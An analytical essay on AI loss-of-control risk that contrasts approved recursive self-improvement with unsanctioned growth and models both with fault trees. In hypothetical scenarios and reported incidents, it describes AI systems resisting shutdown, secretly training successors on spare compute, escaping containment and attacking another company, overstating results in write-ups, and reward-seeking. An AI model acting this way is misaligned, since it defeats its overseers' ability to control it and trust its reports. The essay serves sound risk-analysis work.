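# Sanctioned and Unsanctioned AI Capability Growth as Separate Paths to Catastrophe

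## What separates sanctioned from unsanctioned capability growth

An AI system can become dangerous because people deliberately made it more capable, or because it became more capable after they had decided that it should not. Writers have worried about machines outgrowing human control since the early 1950s, but they have often treated these two routes as one problem. The routes deserve separate treatment because a safeguard that blocks one can fail to block the other.

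Suppose a company lets its best model help design the next one. After each generation, a safety committee reads the test results, the chief executive signs off, and work on the successor begins. Everybody involved knows what the programme is for. The third generation picks up an aim that nobody intended, but its test results still look good, and the models it helps to build inherit the aim. The committee approves a fourth, fifth and sixth generation. The sixth is capable enough to pursue the aim against human opposition, and does so. People permanently lose control of the company's data centres, and then of much else.

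Now suppose the committee stops at the third generation. It distrusts the test results, so it forbids further training, caps the model's computing power and leaves it only routine programming work. Over the following weeks the model uses spare machines in the company's own data centre to train a better version of itself. Nobody approved this, and nobody notices until the better version is too capable to shut down, which is the same outcome as if the committee had continued.

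The first of these stories, the approved programme, is a case of sanctioned growth, and the second, the frozen model, is a case of unsanctioned growth. "Sanctioned" here means approved, not penalised as in trade sanctions. The two labels are useful descriptions but not established terms in the field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) has a long glossary of the field with no entry for either.

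### The terms

Capability growth is an increase in what an AI system or its successors can do, whether through better algorithms, further training, more computing power or more copies. It differs from an increase in access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, distinguish a system's capabilities from its "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and its "permissions", the authorisations to use them. A company that connects an unchanged model to a power grid increases the model's access. That is a different decision from training a stronger model, though it may be just as reckless. The distinction is less clear for computing power, because a system that gains access to more machines can also run more copies of itself.

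Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes RSI as a stated ambition of the leading developers, which already delegate much of their research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. RSI can be sanctioned or unsanctioned. The approved programme is an example of RSI with approval, while the frozen model completes one round of RSI without it.

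Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its developers intend. Some authors leave open whose intentions count, so that a system might be aligned with its users or with society as a whole. Older writing uses "friendly" instead. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions on the whole benefit humanity and are generally benevolent. A system that faithfully serves a developer with vicious plans is therefore aligned with that developer but not friendly. In both stories the developers mean well, so this difference does not affect either one.

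Loss of control is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues surveyed the literature and found no agreed definition. One definition they collected, from a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers a system that alters its safety constraints "without authorization", which could include a fairly small deviation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that much of the existing work never defines control. Both invented stories end at the severe extreme, so these disagreements don't affect them.

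Loss of control is also different from misalignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, while sufficient safety measures might still control an unaligned one. The company with the frozen model was relying on such measures, having given up on knowing the system's aims and trusted its limits to hold.

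A threat model is a step-by-step account of how harm would come about, which people can use to check their safeguards. The accounts of sanctioned and unsanctioned capability growth are both rough threat models. Someone who wanted to estimate their probabilities would put them on separate branches of a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure.

### Three questions that classify a case

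Did someone with authority approve the growth? Did they know in substance what was happening? Could they still have stopped it?

Approval means a decision by a person entitled to make it. Pistillo and colleagues use "authorization" for the final yes or no on steps where a mistake would do serious damage or be difficult to undo, such as starting a costly training run, deploying a model inside the company or weakening the oversight of AI agents. Senior staff and safety committees still hold that power at the leading companies. An engineer who forgets to switch off a job has approved nothing. (Whether an AI agent to which the company has delegated sign-off can approve anything is one of the disputed cases.)

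The question about knowledge is there because people can approve a change without understanding it. If a committee signs off on a "routine efficiency update" that is really a new and much stronger model, it has not approved the growth in capability. Reviewers who see little of what AI agents do can authorise a great deal that they do not understand. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-generated work forces reviewers to choose between rubber-stamping it and passing the review to more AI agents. They report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them.

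For growth to count as sanctioned, the approvers must know what kind of training is involved, how much computing power it uses, and roughly how capable the resulting system will be. They need not be right about the system's aims. If they had to be, the approved programme would count as unsanctioned, since the committee would surely have refused had it known what the third generation was pursuing. Sanctioned growth could then never end in an alignment disaster, by definition, and the category would exclude the mistake it is meant to cover. The committee understood the growth it approved, but its mistake was misjudged alignment, which is a developer's false belief that a system is aligned well enough to receive more capability or freedom.

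Sanctioned growth can become unsanctioned when the operator loses the ability to stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition of loss of control, which appears in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), combines two conditions: the system departs from its "authorised constraints", and the operator can no longer prevent the unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. The first condition concerns approval and the second concerns the ability to stop, and they can occur at different times. In the approved programme, the committee could have halted the work after any of the first five generations. Once it can no longer do so, its earlier approvals do not cover further changes the system makes to itself, so even this case may end with some unsanctioned growth. The case should still be classified by the growth that made catastrophe possible, which here is the growth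 the committee approved.

Nobody approved the frozen model's capability growth or knew about it. For several weeks, someone could have stopped it if they had looked, but after that nobody could.

The distinction between sanctioned and unsanctioned growth resembles the established one between passive and active loss of control, but the two don't match. Bengio and colleagues, like Uuk and colleagues, call loss of control passive when people hand over so many decisions that oversight stops working, and active when systems undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both and adds that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Sanctioned growth can lead to active loss of control. In the approved programme, for example, every step of growth had approval, yet the system actively resists at the end.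 The passive/active distinction describes how people lose control, while the question here is how the system became capable enough for that to matter.

### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's two kinds of measure

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, begins this part of the history with Alan Turing, who in 1951 described how machines might learn and improve, and concluded that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence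 explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he was not mainly writing a warning. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, combines two things that later writers separated. Docility concerns what the machine is disposed to do, while control seems to concern what people can prevent it from doing. In Good's sentence, control depends on docility because the instructions for controlling the machine come from the machine. If it is not docile, its advice on containment is worth very little. Good's intelligence explosion is, on the natural reading, a sanctioned one, because people build the first machine for what it can do. He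 had already given a version of the argument in 1959, in which everything depended on giving the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the separation explicit in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Motivation selection tries to prevent bad outcomes by shaping what an AI wants to do. Capability control tries to prevent them by restricting what it can do. The encyclopedia entry *Motivation selection method* names four techniques of the motivational kind:

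- direct specification, which means writing the system's goals or rules out explicitly;
- domesticity, which means giving it only modest goals;
- indirect normativity, which means specifying a procedure for working out the right goals in place of the goals themselves;
- augmentation, which means starting from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and enhancing it.

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarises Bostrom's main methods of capability control. Boxing restricts the system's contact with the outside world. Stunting limits its faculties or its information. Tripwires are tests, run without the system's knowledge, that shut it down if it crosses a boundary. Bostrom also listed incentives, which arrange the system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher explains that capability limits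 should keep the system from threatening people whatever its motives turn out to be.

In the approved programme, the company deliberately removes limits on the system's capability because it believes the system's motives are good. If that belief is false, nothing else prevents the sixth generation from causing a disaster, so the measures that matter are those that shape the system's motives and honestly check whether the shaping worked. Stronger containment would not have saved this company, because its own committee would have lifted it after a good set of test results.

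In the case of the frozen model, the company had already decided not to trust the system's motives. It needed limits that would hold against a system that might try to work around them, and its limits failed. Stronger containment, tighter control of computing power, or an alarm that someone acted on could each have changed the outcome.

Good motives, though, would have prevented both disasters, since an aligned model would have stayed frozen when told to, while good limits prevent only the disaster in which people keep them in place. Limits still deserve some of the effort because nobody can yet confirm a system's motives with much confidence, which is why the company froze the model.

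*Superintelligence 13* argues that limits such as boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a powerful system without offering a way to use it fully, and that a less careful rival may overtake whoever relies on them. Its rejoinder is that a constrained system might still be nearly as useful, or might help people reach a more stable position. Either way, developers are under pressure to remove the limits. A company that tires of its frozen model will look for reasons to believe the model is aligned and then unfreeze it, which makes any further capability growth sanctioned. Danaher notes, in an essay carried by IEET, that Bostrom wanted one kind of method or the other in place before superintelligence arrived, since it might be impossible to constrain the system afterwards.

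The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in the same reading-group guide, called AIs reprogramming themselves on their own "the least likely of many scenarios". He may be right about the frozen model, but his objection has much less force against the approved programme, because there a company asks the AI to rewrite itself.

### Two distinctions that cut across this one

The distinction between misuse and accident depends on human intent. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, and a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Nobody in either story wanted the outcome, so both are accidents. But sanctioned growth can also lead to misuse. A government could approve every step of a programme, get a perfectly obedient system and use it against its own citizens. A person can also cause unsanctioned growth deliberately.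 Bengio and colleagues say that someone might instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. An employee who gave the frozen model that instruction would not thereby have approved its growth on the company's behalf. If a thief trains a stolen model further, that growth counts as neither sanctioned nor unsanctioned here, because the thief, not the system, brings it about.

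Both sanctioned and unsanctioned growth can be slow. The approved programme could take ten years, and the frozen model could gather computing power so gradually that no single week looked odd. Many readers have taken the suddenness of Good's explosion to be essential to the worry, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put less emphasis on rapid escalation and recursive self-improvement than earlier authors had. He still put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised it to above 10 per cent the following year. Pistillo and colleagues likewise hold that the risks of delegating AI research to AI agents do not depend on an intelligence explosion.

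Speed does affect whether growth can be stopped. If AI-run research squeezed several years of progress into one, as some forecasts cited by Pistillo and colleagues suggest, a committee might have days instead of months to reconsider an approval. The people watching a frozen model would also have less time between the first sign of trouble and the point where shutting it down no longer works.

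## Where the two pathways divide in a probability model

A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to its causes. The disaster, or "top event", goes at the top, with its causes underneath and their causes underneath those. Logic gates join the layers. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event directly below the gate happens, while for an OR gate any one of them is enough. Anyone who can put a probability on each event at the bottom can calculate a probability for the disaster.

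An event tree runs in the opposite direction, starting from one event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and following it forwards through a series of forks where a safety system either works or doesn't. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both methods to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US nuclear report.

In the stories of the approved programme and the frozen model, the important fork is the committee's verdict on whether the third generation is safe. ASI-PATH, a fault tree for AI catastrophe, nearly includes this fork but leaves it out.

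### The six conditions in ASI-PATH

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents ASI-PATH, a model of one kind of disaster. In this scenario, an AI recursively improves itself until it becomes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The ASI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's phrase for a lead big enough to dominate the world completely, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to an ASI is not a catastrophe in itself, though they do not commit to that view.

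The top event therefore needs two things: the ASI has a decisive advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each of these needs three conditions, so six must hold together. These three give the ASI its advantage:

1. *Takeoff is possible.* A takeoff is a run of successively more intelligent AIs that ends in superintelligence. Some researchers doubt that people will ever build human-level AI, or that such an AI could build its way up from there. If they are right, the other five conditions don't matter.
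2. *Someone creates a seed AI*, meaning one able to start the process. Candidates include an emulation of a whole human brain and a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than people at most things but good at coding and AI research. People build the seed deliberately in both the approved programme and the frozen model, so this condition cannot separate them.
3. *Containment fails.* Containment has two layers. Takeoff limits stop an AI from improving itself, or stop its successors from carrying on. Superintelligence containment restrains an ASI that already exists. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either layer fails, and in the next sentence that the AI must take off and then also go uncontained. Only the "and" reading fits their definition, since an ASI inside a working cage has gained no advantage.

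The other three make its actions unsafe:

4. *Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.* Some researchers want mathematical proof before launch that the goals are safe and will stay so. Others would train the AI towards safe goals while it grows, which requires a takeoff slow enough for people to intervene. Either approach can fail because nobody tried it, because the theory was wrong, because of a coding error or because an adversary interfered.
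5. *The AI does not make its own goals safe.* A few writers expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative. Against them, Steve Omohundro argued that even the goal of playing chess well could be unsafe, because an AI might hoard the world's resources to play better chess.
6. *Nothing deters the ASI.* Deterrence would mean convincing it that a catastrophe is against its own interests. Bostrom argued that an ASI with a decisive advantage would be undeterrable.

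Barrett and Baum attached no probabilities to any of this. In a follow-up, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, did. Because AND gates join all six conditions, the probability of catastrophe is the product of the six:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

They set conditions 1, 2 and 6 to certainty and admitted they had no justification for this. For the rest, they turned a published argument between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel into probabilities. Their reading of Bostrom gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51, and their reading of Goertzel gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1. They weighted the two arguments by their own judgement and got about 0.25, which they thought was probably too high, potentially by orders of magnitude.

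### Where a sanctioned branch fits

The two pathways divide at condition 3. In the detailed version of Barrett and Baum's model, superintelligence containment fails either because the ASI escapes it or because the developers never used any. They give three example reasons for not using any: the developers are unable to, they believe it wouldn't work, or they want the ASI to gain a decisive advantage.

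None of these three reasons quite describes the committee in the approved programme. It could have kept limits in place, and had no particular reason to think they would fail. It lifted them because it believed the system was aligned. The closest reason is wanting the ASI to win, since a developer who wants that presumably trusts its goals, but a company can lift its limits without wanting the ASI to win. The list therefore needs a fourth reason, *the developers wrongly judge the system safe*, to cover sanctioned growth. Sanctioned growth also needs its own node in the layer of takeoff limits. Every node the paper puts there is a limit that fails, whereas a committee that votes for a bigger training run has itself removed the limit.

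An entry for misjudged alignment is easy to add, but it links two halves of the tree that looked separate. Misjudged alignment requires unsafe goals, which belong to condition 4, and it removes containment, which belongs to condition 3. ASI-PATH includes unsafe goals but not whether the developers know about them. Developers will probably contain a system if they know its goals are unsafe, but may not otherwise.

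Multiplying the six probabilities is still valid if each is estimated in light of the others, so that P₃ is the chance that containment fails *given that* the goals are unsafe and the developers have formed some opinion of them. Using a general failure rate for containment instead makes the calculation invalid. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

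Baum and colleagues recognized part of the link. In their model, containment is less likely to fail when people can easily evaluate an AI's values, because people who spot bad values early can act while the AI is still weak. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree sharply about how well people could evaluate those values, but their disagreement moves P₃ only from 0.5 to 0.6. That change seems too small if people stop containing an AI altogether once they judge it safe.

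There is also a link in the other direction. Baum and colleagues point out that strict confinement might leave an AI with less chance to learn human values, which would raise P₄ while lowering P₃.

In ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum draw arrows from possible interventions to the events they could change, and these arrows link the interventions to the correct pathways. An arrow runs from review boards, which could require a project to use containment, to the case where developers never used any. Other arrows run from confinement, and from AIs set to police the first one, to the case where the first AI escapes.

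### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A company builds a capable system with probability 0.5. If it does, the system is misaligned with probability 0.2. When the company assesses a misaligned system, it wrongly judges it safe and expands it with probability 0.5. Otherwise it judges the system unsafe and holds it, as with the frozen model. A held system escapes its limits and grows with probability 0.2. On either route, people fail to recover control with probability 0.5, and that failure results in a catastrophe.

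The sanctioned branch is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The unsanctioned branch has one more step, the escape, so it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005. The same system cannot go down both branches, so the total is their sum, 0.030. (Since the calculation runs forwards from the building of a system, it is strictly an event tree.)

Suppose the company can halve the chance of escape, or halve the chance of misjudging a misaligned system, or do both.

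| Change | Sanctioned | Unsanctioned | Total | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.030 | – |
| Escape falls to 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0275 | 0.0025 |
| Misjudgement falls to 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0075 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.0125 | 0.00375 | 0.01625 | 0.01375 |

Better judgement removes four times as much risk here as better containment. It cuts the sanctioned branch by 0.0125, but the total falls by only 0.010 because the company now holds the misaligned systems it catches, and some of them escape, which increases the unsanctioned branch by half. A company that improved its safety tests but not its containment should therefore expect *more* escapes, and it would be a mistake to read them as proof that the tests had got worse.

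Making both improvements removes 0.01375, more than the 0.0125 sum of their separate effects, because better judgement sends more systems into holding, so better holding applies to more of them.

The result depends on the inputs. Write *m* for the chance of misjudgement, *e* for the chance of escape, and *K* for everything the two branches share (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05). Then:

Total = K × [m + (1 − m) × e]

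Halving misjudgement reduces the risk by K × (m/2) × (1 − e), and halving escape reduces it by K × (e/2) × (1 − m). The first reduction is larger exactly when m is greater than e. K cancels, so the comparison doesn't depend on how likely the system is to exist, how likely it is to be misaligned or how good people are at recovering control.

The ranking would reverse for a company with careful assessors but poor containment. Suppose it misjudges a misaligned system with probability 0.1, and a held system escapes with probability 0.6. The sanctioned branch then contributes 0.005 and the unsanctioned branch 0.027, for a total of 0.032. Halving the escape probability lowers the total to 0.0185. Halving the misjudgement probability lowers it only to 0.031, because most of the additional systems the company catches escape anyway.

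In the original example, if no held system ever escaped, the total would be 0.025, all of it from the sanctioned branch. If the company never misjudged a misaligned system, the total would be 0.010, all of it from escapes.

The example gives people the same chance of recovering control on both branches, but an escaped system might be harder to find and stop than one running on the company's own machines. If so, the quantities to compare are the chance of misjudgement times the chance of failed recovery after an approved expansion, and the chance of escape times the chance of failed recovery after an escape. With the original inputs, the first is 0.25 and the second is at most 0.2, so better judgement would still help more even if nobody ever recovered from an escape.

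The example also assumes that all held systems are equally likely to escape. The extra systems that better tests catch are ones that passed the old tests, and they may also be better at escaping. If they escaped with probability 0.4, halving misjudgement would leave a total of 0.0225, not 0.020.

The third simplification is that the model leaves out how hard each probability is to reduce. Halving the chance of escape might take a year of security work, while nobody may know how to halve the chance of misjudgement.

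### How other taxonomies divide the field

A taxonomy of AI catastrophes can cover every case without being useful. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) gives the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. A taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests what to do about them.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (on purpose, by mistake, through their environment, or independently). *The AI risk repository* (2024) used his table as the starting framework for its own causal taxonomy. Recursive self-improvement falls under "independently", regardless of who approved it, while misaligned goals fall under "by mistake", so the approved programme could go under either. The frozen model fits "independently", or "on purpose" if a sympathetic outsider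 frees it. Yampolskiy conceded that most problems fit several categories, and he was mainly worried about people who deliberately build malevolent AI, which nobody does in either story.

*TASRA* sorts harms by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Two of its six types look close to the distinction between sanctioned and unsanctioned growth. "Worse than expected" covers well-meant interventions that go wrong. The approved programme fits it well, provided nobody at the company ignored a warning, since *TASRA* has a separate type for wilful indifference. "Bigger than expected" includes failures of containment, so the frozen model could belong there. But that type also includes an advice chatbot with no unsanctioned capability, which its makers release deliberately and which becomes far more popular than they planned.

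Critch and Russell objected that Yampolskiy's scheme assumes a system's creators share a single intention. Sorting growth by approval similarly assumes a developer with identifiable people in charge. *TASRA* describes a scenario in which companies hand their management to AI one after another, until a web of automated firms runs itself and nobody can stop it. Nobody approved the whole web, though each company may have approved its own part. Neither branch of the worked example covers this case, which could well be the more likely disaster.

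The pathway models of 2025 describe in more detail how harm unfolds. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks along seven dimensions and draws a causal chain for each, without probabilities. Sudden loss of control, where a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, has a different chain from gradual loss of control, where many AIs slowly displace people from the economy. Both the approved programme and the frozen model would count as sudden if they advanced fast enough. For sudden loss of control, Chin recommends halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. This would have saved the first company, but the second had already halted development, and its model continued the work on its own.

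Stix and colleagues classified cases by outcome rather than by the route that led there. In Uuk and colleagues' summary of the scheme, a "deviation" does little harm and is easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control does great harm but people can still interrupt it, and "strict" loss of control does great harm and people can't interrupt it. The scheme corresponds to the last step of the worked example, where people either recover control or don't, and it works the same way on both branches.

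### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this whole style of reasoning, which they describe in the subtitle of their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They grant that evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, but argue that governments still have to set priorities and give little attention to risks such as alien invasion. They think forecasts of rare or unique events in systems that aren't purely physical should not guide policy.

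The objection is a good one because nobody has a record of how often companies misjudge systems capable enough to take over, and each of the figures above could be wrong by a factor of ten. Baum and colleagues' estimates of 0.51 and 0.1 differ fivefold, even though both use the same tree and fix half its inputs.

One reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating probabilities because they make forecasters accountable. Others can check who is consistently right about AI progress, where questions resolve every few months. Such a record is less helpful for judging forecasts of a catastrophe that can happen at most once, since a forecaster with an excellent record on benchmarks may have no special insight into catastrophe.

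A better reply is that the model's structure is useful even if its probabilities cannot be estimated reliably. Barrett and Baum defended ASI-PATH this way, as a guide to which events to watch and which interventions might help. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also refuse to estimate a probability of extinction, and they add that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the other steps. If a laboratory shows that a model can escape a test environment, that is evidence about *e* but not about the sanctioned branch, which requires no escape.

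This reply has limits. Jackson and colleagues note that people dispute the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios as well as the numbers. Classical risk assessment also depends on engineers listing in advance the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI than for a reactor. ASI-PATH, for example, marks some of its gates "AND/OR?" because it was unclear which type they should be. Touzet and colleagues also insist that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. A company with money for either better assessors or better containment can't decide between them from a diagram alone.

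But the company can make this choice without a full set of probabilities. One option is to grade the evidence for each dangerous property, as Uuk and colleagues do, instead of estimating how likely it is. For systems available up to mid-2025, they rated strategic deception, which could cause misjudgement, as "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication, which could follow an escape, as "speculative". These grades describe the quality of the evidence, so they don't show which event is more probable. Still, if the structure of the worked example is roughly right, the company only has to decide whether it is more likely to misjudge a misaligned system or to let one escape, which is much easier than determining whether either probability is 0.2.

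## How an authorised self-improvement programme can end in catastrophe

The sanctioned branch of the worked example depended heavily on *m*, the chance that a company judges a misaligned system safe and expands it. Nobody knows *m* for any real company. But in 2026 the leading developers published a good deal about how they use AI to build AI, and researchers found several reasons a developer might misjudge whether the resulting system is safe.

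An approved programme runs in a loop. Someone chooses a research direction, builds the code and data, trains a model and tests it. Someone with authority approves the result, and the new model then works on its successor. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without people: a model gathers its own training data, selects the best, trains on it and refines its answers, while automatic evaluation guides the next round.

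Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has got that far. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, claimed only that "some basic, preliminary forms of RSI [recursive self-improvement] have started" in his newsletter, Import AI (2026).

### What people still do at each step

People still choose the direction of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's staff set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its coding agents write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* finds that Claude models still lag well behind people in choosing goals.

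Anthropic has also tested how well its models make smaller, day-to-day research choices. Its staff found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model in November 2025.

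The human had chosen badly in all of those moments, so Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well. The models' suggestions beat the human's choice in only about 20% of these. If a researcher chooses badly in a fraction *q* of moments, the model has the better idea in a fraction 0.64*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) of all moments, which is more than half only when *q* is above about 0.68. A researcher who chose badly three times out of four might benefit from handing these choices to the model, but presumably few of Anthropic's researchers choose badly that often.

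By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People direct and review the work, and their review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now also checks every proposed change. When Anthropic ran it on old code, it found roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

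By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI was counting running time in eight-hour units, so an agent that spends all afternoon on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem. Humans also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

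Agents also help maintain training runs. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little guidance. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally take two or three days. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

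Models do much of the work in testing. A Claude model judged the 129 moments, and another determines which coding sessions count as successes in Anthropic's statistics. OpenAI uses an automated classifier for the same job. People decide what to measure and what the results mean.

People also keep final approval. OpenAI says its staff decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But the committee that approves a new model may rely on code that few people have read closely, experiments run by AI agents and scores assigned by another model. Its members can understand the capability growth they are approving and still have little independent evidence about the model's aims.

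### Whether the loop can run on incremental work

Inventing a new method is a different task from speeding up a fixed piece of code. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

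In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined seven public records of progress in algorithms, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of training a small language model. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but METR found no clear change in the pace of progress in any of them.

Anthropic replies to this sort of evidence that AI rarely advances through flashes of genius. Most progress, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. This is reasonable, but under Amdahl's law, which Anthropic itself cites, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at the old pace, the programme runs about 3.6 times faster. However fast the agents become, it can't run more than five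 times faster until they take over some of the remaining 20%.

The approved programme may therefore be slower than its supporters hope. The extra time would help a committee, but it wouldn't improve the committee's judgement. More importantly, both models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results in their write-ups. A committee that relies on such write-ups to approve successors could misjudge both a model's capability and its alignment.

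### Values that fail to generalise

A developer trains a model in some situations and then uses it in others. In an old example, retold in a 2026 paper by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, an AI player was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. The coin was on the right during training, so the two behaviours looked identical until somebody moved it.

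OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls this the fundamental challenge of alignment in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He separates two things a developer might want. Goal alignment means that the model tries to do its task, including what the user meant by it. Value alignment means that the model holds to broad principles even when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. Value alignment is harder to check than goal alignment, which testers can check by setting tasks, because it concerns situations that nobody has thought of yet.

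He describes two main ways to train for it, each with a weakness. In one, an AI grader compares the model's actions with a written set of principles and rewards those that fit. This works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covered. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

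The other way relies on what a model learns from training text, such as examples of well-behaved AI, but later training can undo this. A model under enough pressure to achieve very hard objectives can learn motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still sound aligned but favour whatever helps it achieve those objectives.

Both weaknesses get worse as an approved programme goes on. Each generation works on longer tasks, among more AI agents and with more freedom, so the committee's evidence always comes from slightly milder conditions than those it is approving. Pachocki doubts that anybody will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, at least without help from more powerful AI. Until then, developers have to watch what models do, and reading a model's written reasoning, one of the best ways to do this, is becoming less reliable.

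### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can get high scores by learning to do the task properly or by learning to work out what the grader rewards.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this second habit, reward-seeking, from the better-known problem of reward-hacking. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. For example, a program playing a boat game spun in circles because that scored well, though it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeker reasons about what will score well and then does it. It might consider cheating on a programming test, conclude that the grader would notice, and write the program properly,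 in which case a committee would see only a well-behaved model.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two kinds of good behaviour apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another; in the other copy's, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe what each party wants but not how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then write code, and the difference between them shows whose preferences influence the model more.

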